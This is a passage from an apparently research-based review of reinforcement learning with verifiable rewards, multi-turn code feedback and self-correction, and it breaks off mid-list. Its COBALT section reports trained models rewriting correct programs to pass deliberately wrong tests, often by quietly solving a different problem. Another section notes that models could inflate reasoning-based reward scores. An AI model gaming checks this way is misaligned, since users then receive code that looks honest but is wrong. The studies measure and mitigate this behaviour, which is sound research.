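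Roughly half of the tasks didn't show this fall. To find out what separated the two groups, the researchers trained the same model again with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the one that answered immediately. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. The model's reasoning decayed on the tasks where it didn't improve accuracy, as one would expect when the reward depends only on accuracy.

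Both measures rose reliably where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Where the gain was smaller, SR fell on 63% of tasks. But the threshold isn't sharp. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This exception matters because competition mathematics is much closer to what developers use for RLVR than most of the ReasoningGym puzzles are.

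All of these models are small. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter version, SR generally improved, but CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. Three sizes from one family are too few to extrapolate to much larger models, but the trend agrees with what Arkoudas and Batzoglou saw.

### The argument that answer rewards favour sound reasoning

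In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding right answers indirectly rewards correct reasoning. They count a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) as correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Their main assumption, which they call logical coherence, is that a right answer is more likely after correct reasoning (probability $\alpha$) than after incorrect reasoning (probability $\beta$), so $\alpha > \beta$.

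Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average reward is then $p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$. Subtracting it from $\alpha$ and from $\beta$, and dividing by $\sigma$ as GRPO does, gives the expected advantage of each kind of reasoning in a large group:

$$\text{correct: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{incorrect: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

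Correct reasoning has a positive expected advantage and incorrect reasoning a negative one whenever $\alpha > \beta$, so training should make correct reasoning more common. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40% of its attempts, and reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha = 0.9$ when its reasoning is correct and $\beta = 0.3$ when it is not. The average reward is 0.54, and the expected advantages are about +0.72 for correct reasoning and −0.48 for incorrect reasoning. A third of the right answers still come from incorrect reasoning, but most incorrect attempts fail, so training penalizes incorrect reasoning on average.

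The effect weakens as $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$. On the integer version of $2^x = x^2$, testing small cases almost always works. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.95$ and the same 40% share, the expected advantages shrink to +0.18 and −0.12, and they are zero when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. A model may have learned a bias earlier in training that happens to produce right answers, and RLVR would then reinforce it.

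The proof also applies to any feature of an attempt that correlates with right answers, not just sound logic, so any such feature will have a positive expected advantage. Wen and colleagues substitute "long" and "short" for "correct" and "incorrect", which would explain why responses get longer during training, and perhaps why models overthink easy problems.

Rewarding only the final answer can also discourage derivation, because a model that attempts a derivation may get it wrong. Suppose half of a model's attempts set out to derive the answer and half test small cases. The derivations are sound half the time and otherwise end in a wrong answer, while the small cases give the right answer 80% of the time without proving it. Then $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta$ is about 0.53, so the assumption holds comfortably. But attempted derivations succeed only 50% of the time, compared with 65% for all attempts.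 Their average advantage is therefore −0.31, while that of testing small cases is +0.31. GRPO would favour sound derivations over botched ones, but it would also favour testing small cases over attempting a derivation, so a weak model could stop attempting derivations before it became good at them.

### Measuring correct reasoning with a model judge

To test their theory, Wen and colleagues modified pass@k to create CoT-pass@k, which uses the same formula but counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. In the earlier example, two right answers in eight attempts gave a pass@4 of about 0.79. If only one of the two had correct reasoning, CoT-pass@4 would be 0.5.

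The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model after RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the original model caught up with the trained one or overtook it at large $k$, as usual. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Its lead was widest on the 2025 paper, which came out after the original model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Wen and colleagues conclude that many of the original model's successes at large $k$ were right answers with bad reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on two easier sets of problems and absent on Minerva, which has many questions on physics, a subject the mathematical training data didn't cover.

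The researchers also repeated the RLVR training to see when the improvement began. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising. After 180 steps, the model was getting nearly every easy training question right, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. Nearly every attempt on those questions then earns the full reward, so GRPO has almost no signal for correcting the flawed reasoning.

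All of these results depend on the verdicts of a judge model, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Wen and colleagues used it because there were too many solutions to read by hand, and they themselves checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems. The judge assessed each solution several times, and they reported results under three rules, which required at least one, a majority, or all of the verdicts to be favourable. The trained model scored well even under the strictest rule.

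Later results are a reason to be cautious about judges of this kind. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested much newer models on proofs and found balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect proofs) between 76.6% and 87.7%. Changing the prompt could cut GPT-5.2's score by 27.3%. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen3 models look for errors in their own answers to olympiad problems, the models flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers.

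The judge's leniency alone probably didn't create the trained model's lead, though. Suppose the original model reaches the right answer 50 times in 1,024 attempts, always by bad reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad solutions. There is then a 92% chance that the judge accepts at least one and the problem counts as solved. Such errors help whichever model reaches more right answers by bad reasoning, and according to Wen and colleagues that is the original model. A more serious worry is that the judge might be biased toward the way trained models write, or against terse but valid solutions from the original model. Repeated votes by the same judge wouldn't remove that bias.

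### Where the two accounts disagree

Wen and colleagues measure whether the steps are correct, while Yu and colleagues measure whether the answer depends on the steps and whether a reader could follow them. If a model recalled an answer and then wrote a flawless proof of it, the response would count as a success on CoT-pass@k but could still have a CIR near zero. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Both found increases on competition mathematics, where Yu and colleagues' measures rose on the hard MATH problems.

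They do conflict on tasks where SR fell towards zero. Reasoning too vague for a verifier to follow can't be complete, so it doesn't meet Wen and colleagues' definition of correct. Their theorem implies that such reasoning should become rarer, yet on these tasks it became more common while accuracy improved. The most likely explanation is that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were nearly equal. Yu and colleagues' direct-answer experiment supports this, because the model did no worse without reasoning on the tasks where its reasoning was worst. Another possibility is that the small model almost never produced a complete argument on these tasks. The theorem assumes large groups of attempts, but a group of eight would then often contain no complete argument for GRPO to reinforce.

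Wen and colleagues therefore seem right about hard problems whose answers are difficult to guess, provided the model already reasons correctly some of the time. Their theorem goes too far in extending this to any prompt. Even where the argument works, the change in the model may be fairly shallow. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing which outputs a model tends to produce, and leaves its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors largely unchanged. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' account, which only requires correct reasoning to become more frequent.

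### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one was to train the model on good reasoning before RLVR. For eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning, leaving out the final answers so that it would learn a method rather than the results, and ran RLVR as usual.

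| Example solutions before RLVR | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from a plateau of around 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Even two examples made a difference. This suggests that the model could learn to reason usefully on these tasks but rarely started to do so on its own, so the answer reward usually had no useful reasoning to reinforce. Wen and colleagues similarly conclude from their theory that developers often need to fine-tune a model towards proper reasoning before RLVR can improve it further.

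The other remedy changes the reward and needs no example solutions. In separate runs, Yu and colleagues added either the SR score or the CIR score to the ordinary reward for a right answer, estimating CIR from ten cuts to save computation. Raising one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. The added rewards didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly solve to begin with. A model could inflate its SR score by repeating the question in its reasoning, because the verifier would then have the question either way. SR still showed gains when the researchers removed such paraphrases before scoring, which resolved most of this concern. In principle, a model could also inflate its CIR score by keeping its answer unlikely until the last few lines, whatever those lines contain.

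Neither addition rewards a model for being logically correct, so a reader could follow the reasoning to an answer and still find that it does not prove the answer. Checking the steps is an older idea. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) cites 2022 work by Uesato and colleagues on mathematical word problems. In that work, training on final answers alone needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, and supervising the steps greatly reduced the errors in them.

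Mang and colleagues applied this idea to RLVR by using a model to grade each whole solution against a problem-specific rubric, with marks taken off for faults such as miracle steps. With 1,024 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one correct and acceptably reasoned solution rose from 26.7% under answer-only training to 62.6%. Miracle steps became 71% less common. But the gap between right answers and verified ones narrowed only from 31.2 to 21.3 points, so many unsound solutions still reached the right answer. The method also needs a rubric for every problem and a reliable grader, whereas an answer checker needs only the answer. In DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), the model does part of the grading itself by learning to look for flaws in its proofs before it submits them.

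## What models learn when test results come back during training

When test results come back during the episode, a model might learn to read an error message and fix the fault behind it, or it might just learn to write something different after each failure until a version passes. Neither habit works without tests, so when there are none, performance depends on the model's first program. Training that allows retries gives the model less incentive to get that program right.

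### One episode from start to finish

Gehring and colleagues give an example from the 70-billion-parameter model they trained with RLEF. The task is to find the largest remainder that $a$ can leave when divided by $b$, where $l \leq b \leq a \leq r$. For $l = 8$ and $r = 26$ the answer is 12, because 26 divided by 14 leaves 12 and no other pair leaves more.

1. The model's first program prints half of $r$, rounded down, whenever $l$ is small enough. For 8 and 26 it prints 13.
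2. The program fails a public test, and the model sees the failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
3. The second program checks the divisors from $l$ to $r$ one by one. The method is right, but a test case with $r = 999{,}999{,}999$ would take about two minutes, which is over the time limit.
4. The third program is both correct and fast, and the system scores it on the hidden tests.

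In this case the messages were informative. The first showed a case where the model's formula failed, and a timeout indicates a different kind of fault from a wrong output. Feedback is often more limited, though, since the median problem in the validation and test sets has only one public test.

The training software then has to divide the credit among the three programs. Gehring and colleagues use PPO, an older method than GRPO, which trains a second network to predict the final reward. Their version makes one prediction $V_t$ at the start of each turn. The advantage of turn $t$ is the total reward from that turn to the end of the episode, minus the prediction:

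$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}R_i-V_t$$

Suppose the network estimates a 20% chance of success before the first program, 10% after the first failure and 50% after the second. With a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, its predicted rewards are −0.6, −0.8 and 0. If the third program succeeds, the three turns get advantages of +1.6, +1.8 and +1.0 (ignoring some small penalties). Training therefore reinforces the first two programs even though both were wrong.

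If the first program had been right, the episode would have ended there with the same advantage of +1.6, because this reward gives no bonus for being right the first time. A wrong first program is worse only because the episode is then more likely to fail, and a failed episode would have an advantage of −0.4.

The 8B model solved 16.0% of the test problems when the network made one prediction per turn, but 13.7% when the network made a separate prediction for every token.

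### Repair or resampling

Gehring and colleagues compared several ways of training Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each version solved 165 unseen competition problems within three tries.

| Training | Solved within three tries (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 10.5 |
| One program per episode | 10.9 |
| One program per episode, plus a separate repair model | 12.6 |
| Three programs per episode, test results withheld | 10.9 |
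| Three programs per episode, with test results | 16.0 |

To build the repair model, the researchers collected 1.48 million failed programs and paired each with a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem. That solution might use a different approach, so the repair model probably learned to rewrite programs more than to fix them. The repair model raised the score of the model trained on single programs by 1.7 points, about a third of the gain from multi-turn training.

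In the version with results withheld, the model received only an instruction to try again. Its score of 10.9% suggests that practice in writing three programs helps little without the test results. But this version also changed the stopping rule. The episode always continued to the third program, even if an earlier one had passed the public tests, so the model could replace a correct program with a wrong one. This may explain some of the five-point gap.

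In another experiment, the researchers changed the feedback that fully trained models received during testing. They showed the model errors from an incorrect program for an unrelated problem instead of errors from its own program. The episode still ended when the model's own program passed the real public tests, so the model could tell whether its program had passed but not why it had failed. Successful fixes became much rarer. The share of episodes that ended in a correct program also fell, and the drop was larger at higher turn limits.

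The trained models therefore use the content of the error messages. But without relevant messages, the chance that at least one of ten episodes succeeded fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues infer that the models then keep trying different programs, and that this works nearly as well with enough attempts.

Irrelevant errors might do more harm than no explanation, since the model could waste a turn fixing a fault its program doesn't have, so a bare verdict is a fairer comparison. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama 3.1 8B in two-turn episodes, with a much larger model writing a critique of the first answer. In some runs, they replaced the critique with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect. Accuracy with a second turn was lower in those runs than in runs with critiques, on both a logic puzzle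 and competition mathematics.

RLEF also taught the models the more basic habit of changing a program that failed. Before training, they often returned the same program after reading an error message. After training, they made larger changes, which helps even if the changes have little to do with the error.

RLEF helps less when the model gets many tries. With three programs per problem, it raised the 8B model's solve rate by about half, from 10.5% to 16.0%. With 100 programs and ten submissions, the rate rose by only about a sixth, from 24.8% to 28.7%. Gehring and colleagues think this is partly because the model writes a narrower range of programs after training. As the number of tries grows, targeted repair seems to matter less and resampling more.

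### Whether a wrong first program does lasting harm

*Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* argues that it doesn't. The paper, which calls its method μCode, claims that programming is "one-step recoverable", meaning that a correct program is always reachable in a single turn, whatever the model has written so far. The argument is that a program's correctness depends only on the problem $x$ and never on earlier attempts. If $R(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct program $y$ and 0 for a wrong one, the advantage of submitting $y$ under an ideal policy is

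$$A^*(s,y)=R(x,y)-\max_{y'}R(x,y')$$

Here $s$ is everything that has happened in the episode, and it doesn't appear on the right-hand side. For a solvable problem, a correct program has an advantage of 0 and a wrong one has −1, at every point in the episode. A mistake uses up one turn but does no lasting damage. But an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't get it back, whatever it writes next.

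μCode simplifies training for tasks where early mistakes don't limit later attempts. The model writes programs over several turns, and a learned verifier picks the best one for each problem. μCode then trains the model to write that program from every point in the episode, including the bare prompt. The paper proves that the trained model's shortfall from an ideal policy grows in proportion to the number of turns, whereas it can grow with the square of that number in tasks where mistakes have lasting effects.

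How much the first attempt matters then depends on the reward. μCode gives the first program the same target as the last, so the first attempt matters as much as any other. RLEF's reward depends only on how the episode ends, so an ideal programmer would lose nothing by wasting the first turn, as long as another turn remained.

Real models are far from ideal programmers. The claim is that a correct program exists and the model could write it next, which doesn't show how likely the model is to do so. By the same reasoning, every AIME question is one-step recoverable, because the model could always write the right number on its next try.

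*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on μCode's idea and shows its limits. The researchers saved unfinished programming conversations and trained 8B models to write only the next program in each. They then sorted 250 problems by how often a reference model's conversations had contained at least one correct program. The trained Qwen3 model solved 92.6% of the problems where more than three quarters of those conversations had succeeded, but only 7.9% of those where fewer than a quarter had. The researchers note that one more turn may not be enough when the model has misunderstood the problem, has too little information, or has received misleading feedback.

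μCode's own results were mixed as well. With test results and up to three turns, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 58.9% to 62.3% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. On HumanEval, a similar set, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.9%.

### Passing credit back to failed programs

*MURPHY* (2025) is based on the opposite intuition, that a failed program can be valuable because of what its errors reveal. In its usual setting, the model writes eight programs for a problem. It then gets each failed program back with its test results and writes eight refinements of it, producing up to 64 programs in the second turn. Each program's reward is the share of tests it passes.

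The method then works backwards through this tree. Its main rule, MARS, credits a first program with its own score or that of its best refinement, whichever is higher. An alternative, MERS, averages the program's score with the mean score of its refinements. (MERS can also discount the refinements, which the example below leaves out.)

| First program | Its score | Scores of its eight refinements | Credit under MARS | Credit under MERS |
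|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | None needed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | All 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | Two at 1.0, six at 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.475 |

GRPO then compares the credited scores within each group. Under MARS, program C gets the same positive advantage as program A, which was right from the start. If each refinement had an independent 30% chance of success, about 94% of failed programs would earn full credit. The reward for a correct first program would then almost disappear, as it does when a model can submit eight guesses to an oracle.

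First programs improved, although one would expect them to stagnate or get worse. The table lists accuracy on the first program, before any feedback, and then accuracy when the model can write up to three programs and see test results between them. "Multi-turn GRPO" gives every program in a conversation the final reward, without the backward step.

| Model and benchmark | Before training (%) | Multi-turn GRPO (%) | μCode (%) | MURPHY (%) |
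|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, HumanEval | 37.2 → 46.0 | 39.0 → 41.9 | 35.2 → 41.5 | 45.5 → 52.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MBPP | 19.9 → 29.6 | 28.3 → 33.6 | 22.5 → 31.6 | 29.3 → 39.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, HumanEval | 74.2 → 80.1 | 70.3 → 82.1 | 73.6 → 83.3 | 79.7 → 86.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MBPP | 43.5 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 58.5 | 44.0 → 56.2 | 44.7 → 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, HumanEval | 90.0 → 93.5 | 89.0 → 93.8 | 87.8 → 94.1 | 92.5 → 95.7 |
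| Qwen3 4B, MBPP | 52.1 → 70.9 | 51.5 → 71.4 | 50.9 → 71.9 | 53.3 → 73.3 |

MURPHY scored highest in every row once feedback was available. It also led on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, where Qwen3 4B scored 24.3% after five programs with MURPHY and 20.1% with the best of the other methods.

*MURPHY* attributes these gains mainly to better use of feedback, but its results only partly support this. Averaged over the six rows, MURPHY's models beat their starting models by 4.7 points on the first program and by 5.9 points after feedback, so about four fifths of the improvement appeared before the models saw any test results. After feedback, the lead over the starting model grew from 1.3 to 8.1 points for Qwen3 1.7B on MBPP, which fits the paper's explanation well, but shrank from 8.3 to 6.2 points for OLMo on HumanEval.

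A likely reason the first programs improve is that refinements are also complete programs. Making a correct refinement more probable changes the same weights that the model uses on its first turn. Barakat and colleagues found that, because weights are shared, training on one problem can harm performance on another. Here, sharing weights may help, with training on later turns improving the first.

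The other two methods helped the first program less. Its accuracy fell below the starting model's in three of the six rows with multi-turn GRPO and in four with μCode, though most of these drops are small enough to be noise. None of the comparisons includes a model trained on single programs from the same problems, so they can't show whether feedback helped the first program or whether any reinforcement learning on those problems would have done so.

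### Training with feedback and testing without it

To find out whether feedback during training weakens a model's unaided work, researchers need to train one copy of the model with feedback and another without it, then test both without it. Gehring and colleagues did this for code, and Song and colleagues did it for puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) did it for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They told their model, Qwen2.5 3B, only that its answer was wrong or in the wrong form, then had it try again.

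The table combines the three studies. Figures are percentages of problems solved, and those from Gehring and colleagues are for the test problems.

| | Tested without feedback | Tested with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without feedback | Gehring and colleagues: 9.9 (8B), 27.3 (70B). Song and colleagues: 12.5 to 38.5 on three puzzles, 52.6 on MATH500. Liu and colleagues: higher than the model trained with feedback | Gehring and colleagues: 10.9 (8B), 32.9 (70B). Liu and colleagues: about the same as the model trained with feedback |
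| Trained with feedback | Gehring and colleagues: 9.5 (8B), 30.3 (70B). Song and colleagues: 35.2 to 95.0 on the same puzzles, 52.3 on MATH500. Liu and colleagues: lower than the model trained without it | Gehring and colleagues: 16.0 (8B), 40.1 (70B). Liu and colleagues: about the same as the model trained without it |

When feedback was unavailable, RLEF's 8B model dropped from 16.0% to 9.5%, losing about 40% of its successes, and the 70B model lost about a quarter. The models' scores with test feedback therefore considerably overstate how well they perform without it. But there is no consistent sign that RLEF damaged unaided performance. The 8B model scored only 0.4 points below a copy trained without feedback, and the 70B model scored 3 points above its counterpart. On the validation problems, the order was reversed for both sizes, with the 8B model well ahead of its counterpart and the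 70B model slightly behind.

This test is less strict than it sounds. In the column without feedback, each model wrote three independent programs, and one counted as its submission. Gehring and colleagues use the public tests to select a solution, so a checker could still help even though the model never saw its results. Accuracy on one unselected program would be a stricter measure.

Song and colleagues do measure a single answer. Their table compares ordinary GRPO on one answer, GRPO over two turns, and two methods they designed to improve the first answer using what the model learns from feedback. All figures are for the first answer, with no feedback. The names in brackets are the training problem sets.

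| Task | One-turn GRPO (%) | Two-turn GRPO (%) | Self-distillation (%) | Predicting the critique (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
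| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Most of the differences between one-turn and two-turn GRPO are small. On the AIME, 3.3 points is one question out of 30. The large exception is Binary Matrix, where training with feedback was far better. The starting model solved only 0.1% of those puzzles, so ordinary GRPO would rarely have had a success to learn from, but a critique could lead to one on the second turn. Song and colleagues report that critiques sometimes got a model to stop repeating a mistake, such as claiming that every problem was impossible.

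The last two columns suggest that two-turn GRPO misses much of what a model could learn from feedback. In self-distillation, the model revises its answer after reading the critique, and training then makes the revised answer more probable when the model sees only the question. The method scores each revision against the average for first answers. If a quarter of the first answers are right and every revision is right, each revision has an advantage of 0.75, whereas comparing the revisions with each other would give zero. The other method trains the model to predict the critique. Both methods more than doubled first-answer accuracy on Knights and Knaves, so a model can retain what it learned from feedback if the training objective is designed for that.

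Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training with feedback can do harm. Their models trained with feedback did no better over eight turns than those trained without it, and did noticeably worse when each answer was generated independently. They report the second result as pass@8, but they sampled at temperature 0, where repeated answers are normally the same, so the measure is close to first-answer accuracy.

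The loss may come from the credit that wrong first answers receive when a later answer succeeds. Liu and colleagues tried removing this credit by updating the model only on the last answer of each episode, but the loss remained and overall performance was slightly worse. The change also removed the penalty on wrong first answers in failed episodes, which may be why it didn't help. A reward that shrank with each extra turn narrowed the gap.

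The three studies probably reached different results because they gave different feedback and allowed different numbers of tries. Liu and colleagues gave only a verdict. If they trained over as many turns as they tested, nearly every episode on these easy problems would have succeeded, and GRPO would have provided little training signal for improving the first answer. Song and colleagues allowed one retry after a detailed critique. In *MURPHY*, extending the training from two turns to three left Qwen3 1.7B's first-program accuracy on HumanEval almost unchanged, at 79.3% compared with 79.7%, but three turns is far fewer than eight.

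Two 2026 papers on training models to write GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) address this risk. *MusaCoder* warns that rewarding only the best turn will make the first one worse, and *LEAP* claims that its multi-turn training preserves early accuracy while still teaching the model to debug.

None of these studies makes the table's full comparison for agents that work in a whole repository. Doing so would require training two copies of an agent on the same repair tasks, one able to run the tests and the other receiving only a final score, and then evaluating both with and without the tests. The table has no results for either kind of agent working without tests, and those results matter most for a tool whose users may have none.

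All four cells also lack a measure of whether the reasoning supports the answer, such as CIR or SR. The environment ends each episode, so the results provide little evidence about when a model would stop on its own.

A model might also supply its own feedback. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) has the model predict what its program will print, then use the prediction to decide whether to revise. Training begins with real test results because the model's early predictions may be too inaccurate for it to learn to rely on them.

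### When the feedback is wrong

A model that has learned to rely on test results may follow them even when the tests are wrong. Chen and colleagues tested this by swapping the expected outputs of two public tests in each of 184 programming problems. No correct program can pass the altered tests, and a model that understood the problem could in principle see that they are wrong.

After COBALT training, Qwen3 8B solved 47.0% of these problems with its first program but only 41.4% by the last turn, because it had changed correct programs to satisfy incorrect tests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost accuracy over the turns. GPT-5 tended to follow the most recent message, so it often fixed its program when a correct test followed an incorrect one. Claude's errors accumulated instead.

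Most models rarely wrote the bad expected output directly into the program. More often they treated their first reading of the problem as a mistake and solved a different problem. This error is harder for a user to notice because the program still looks like an honest attempt at the task.

Training made such behaviour more common, with cases rising from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill 8B. GPT-5 classified the cases, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of the 50 they had labelled themselves. The rise may not be an effect of in-episode feedback, because the trained models had also been through ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning, and a more accurate model has more correct programs to spoil.

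Chen and colleagues then added conversations with wrong test results to the training data, while still rewarding programs that were actually correct. The count for Qwen3 8B fell from 855 to 85, and its accuracy on the altered problems now rose over the turns to 50.5%. On LiveCodeBench, where the tests were correct, accuracy fell slightly, apparently because the model had become less likely to act on feedback.

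## What retrying achieves once the checker is removed

With a perfect checker, a model that guesses right 30% of the time succeeds on about 94% of tasks within eight tries. Few users have such a checker. They are more likely to have a test suite with gaps, or only the model's own assessment of its answer, and the value of retrying then depends on how many wrong answers that check accepts.

Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also a share $f$ of the wrong ones, and the model keeps guessing until the checker accepts. On each try, the checker accepts a right answer with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-p)f$. A rejection puts the model back where it started. The chance that the accepted answer is right is therefore

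$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

| First-guess accuracy $p$ | $f=0$ (oracle) | $f=0.2$ | $f=0.5$ | $f=1$ (accepts anything) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The loss is worst on hard tasks. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $1/f$, or by 5 when $f=0.2$. At $p=0.05$, this raises the odds from 1:19 to 5:19, which is still only a 21% chance of being right.

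With a checker that accepts anything, retrying "collapses" to first-guess accuracy, not to zero.

Even a modest error rate in the checker can make guessing the worse strategy. If the checker accepts more than about 9% of wrong answers, the eight quick guesses do worse than one careful attempt, which is right 80% of the time.

Accuracy can also drop below that of the first guess, but only if the checker rejects some right answers. If it accepts a share $c$ of them, the formula becomes $cp/(cp+(1-p)f)$. When $c$ equals $f$, the checker's verdicts carry no information and accuracy is $p$ again. When $c$ is smaller than $f$, the checker accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, and accuracy falls below $p$. A limit on tries adds another risk, because the model may discard a right answer early and run out of tries while holding a wrong one.

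### Tests with gaps

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how far incomplete tests limit retrying. They had models write many programs for the exercises in HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the checker. They then used much larger test suites to find which of the accepted programs were right. One accepted program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests missed this mistake because they contained only whole numbers.

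Models that were less accurate on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Even with unlimited retries, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. They may be right, but the formula predicts the same pattern even if every model's wrong programs pass the tests equally often, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs for each right one.

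Retrying also gets riskier as it goes on. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the researchers classed 58% of the tasks as easy and 42% as hard. Single attempts were right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. The table shows what these figures imply for the first three tries, as percentages of all tasks.

| Try | Tasks still unsolved before it | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Share of accepted programs that are right |
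|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 84 |
| 2 | 33.1 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 58 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 42 |

The easy tasks drop out quickly, so most tasks left by the third try are hard, and a program that passes at that point is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should give up after two tries, even if computation is free.

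Stroebl and colleagues got similar results in experiments that drew 200 programs per task and compared different limits on the number of tries. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. When the harm was great enough, the best choice was not to attempt the task. The risk rose much more slowly for some models, such as Code Llama, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

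### Taking away the answer key

Without tests, the model has to check its own answers. Some early experiments that reported models improving their answers through self-criticism had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure with and without that help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the loop ended as soon as the answer matched the answer key, while in the other the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

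| Model and task | First answer (%) | Key decides when to stop (%) | No key, after two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school word problems) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA (factual questions) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

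Huang and colleagues found that all the gains from retrying disappeared when they removed the answer key, which had kept the models from revising answers that were already right. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 then changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. They conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

Some of the smaller drops could be chance, because most of the samples had only 100 or 200 questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA, measured on 1,221 questions, is far too large to be chance. The researchers suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option. The wording of the request also mattered. After two rounds, Llama 2 scored between 30.5% and 41.5% on GSM8K with three different wordings, well below its first-answer score of 62%.

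A second prompt can also produce a misleading gain by adding instructions the first lacked. In an earlier experiment, models had to write text using a given set of words, and self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

### Where the gain comes from

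Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, separated the checker's verdict from the advice that comes with it. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- Game of 24, where the model combines four numbers to make 24
- graph colouring, where no two connected points may share a colour
- Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks
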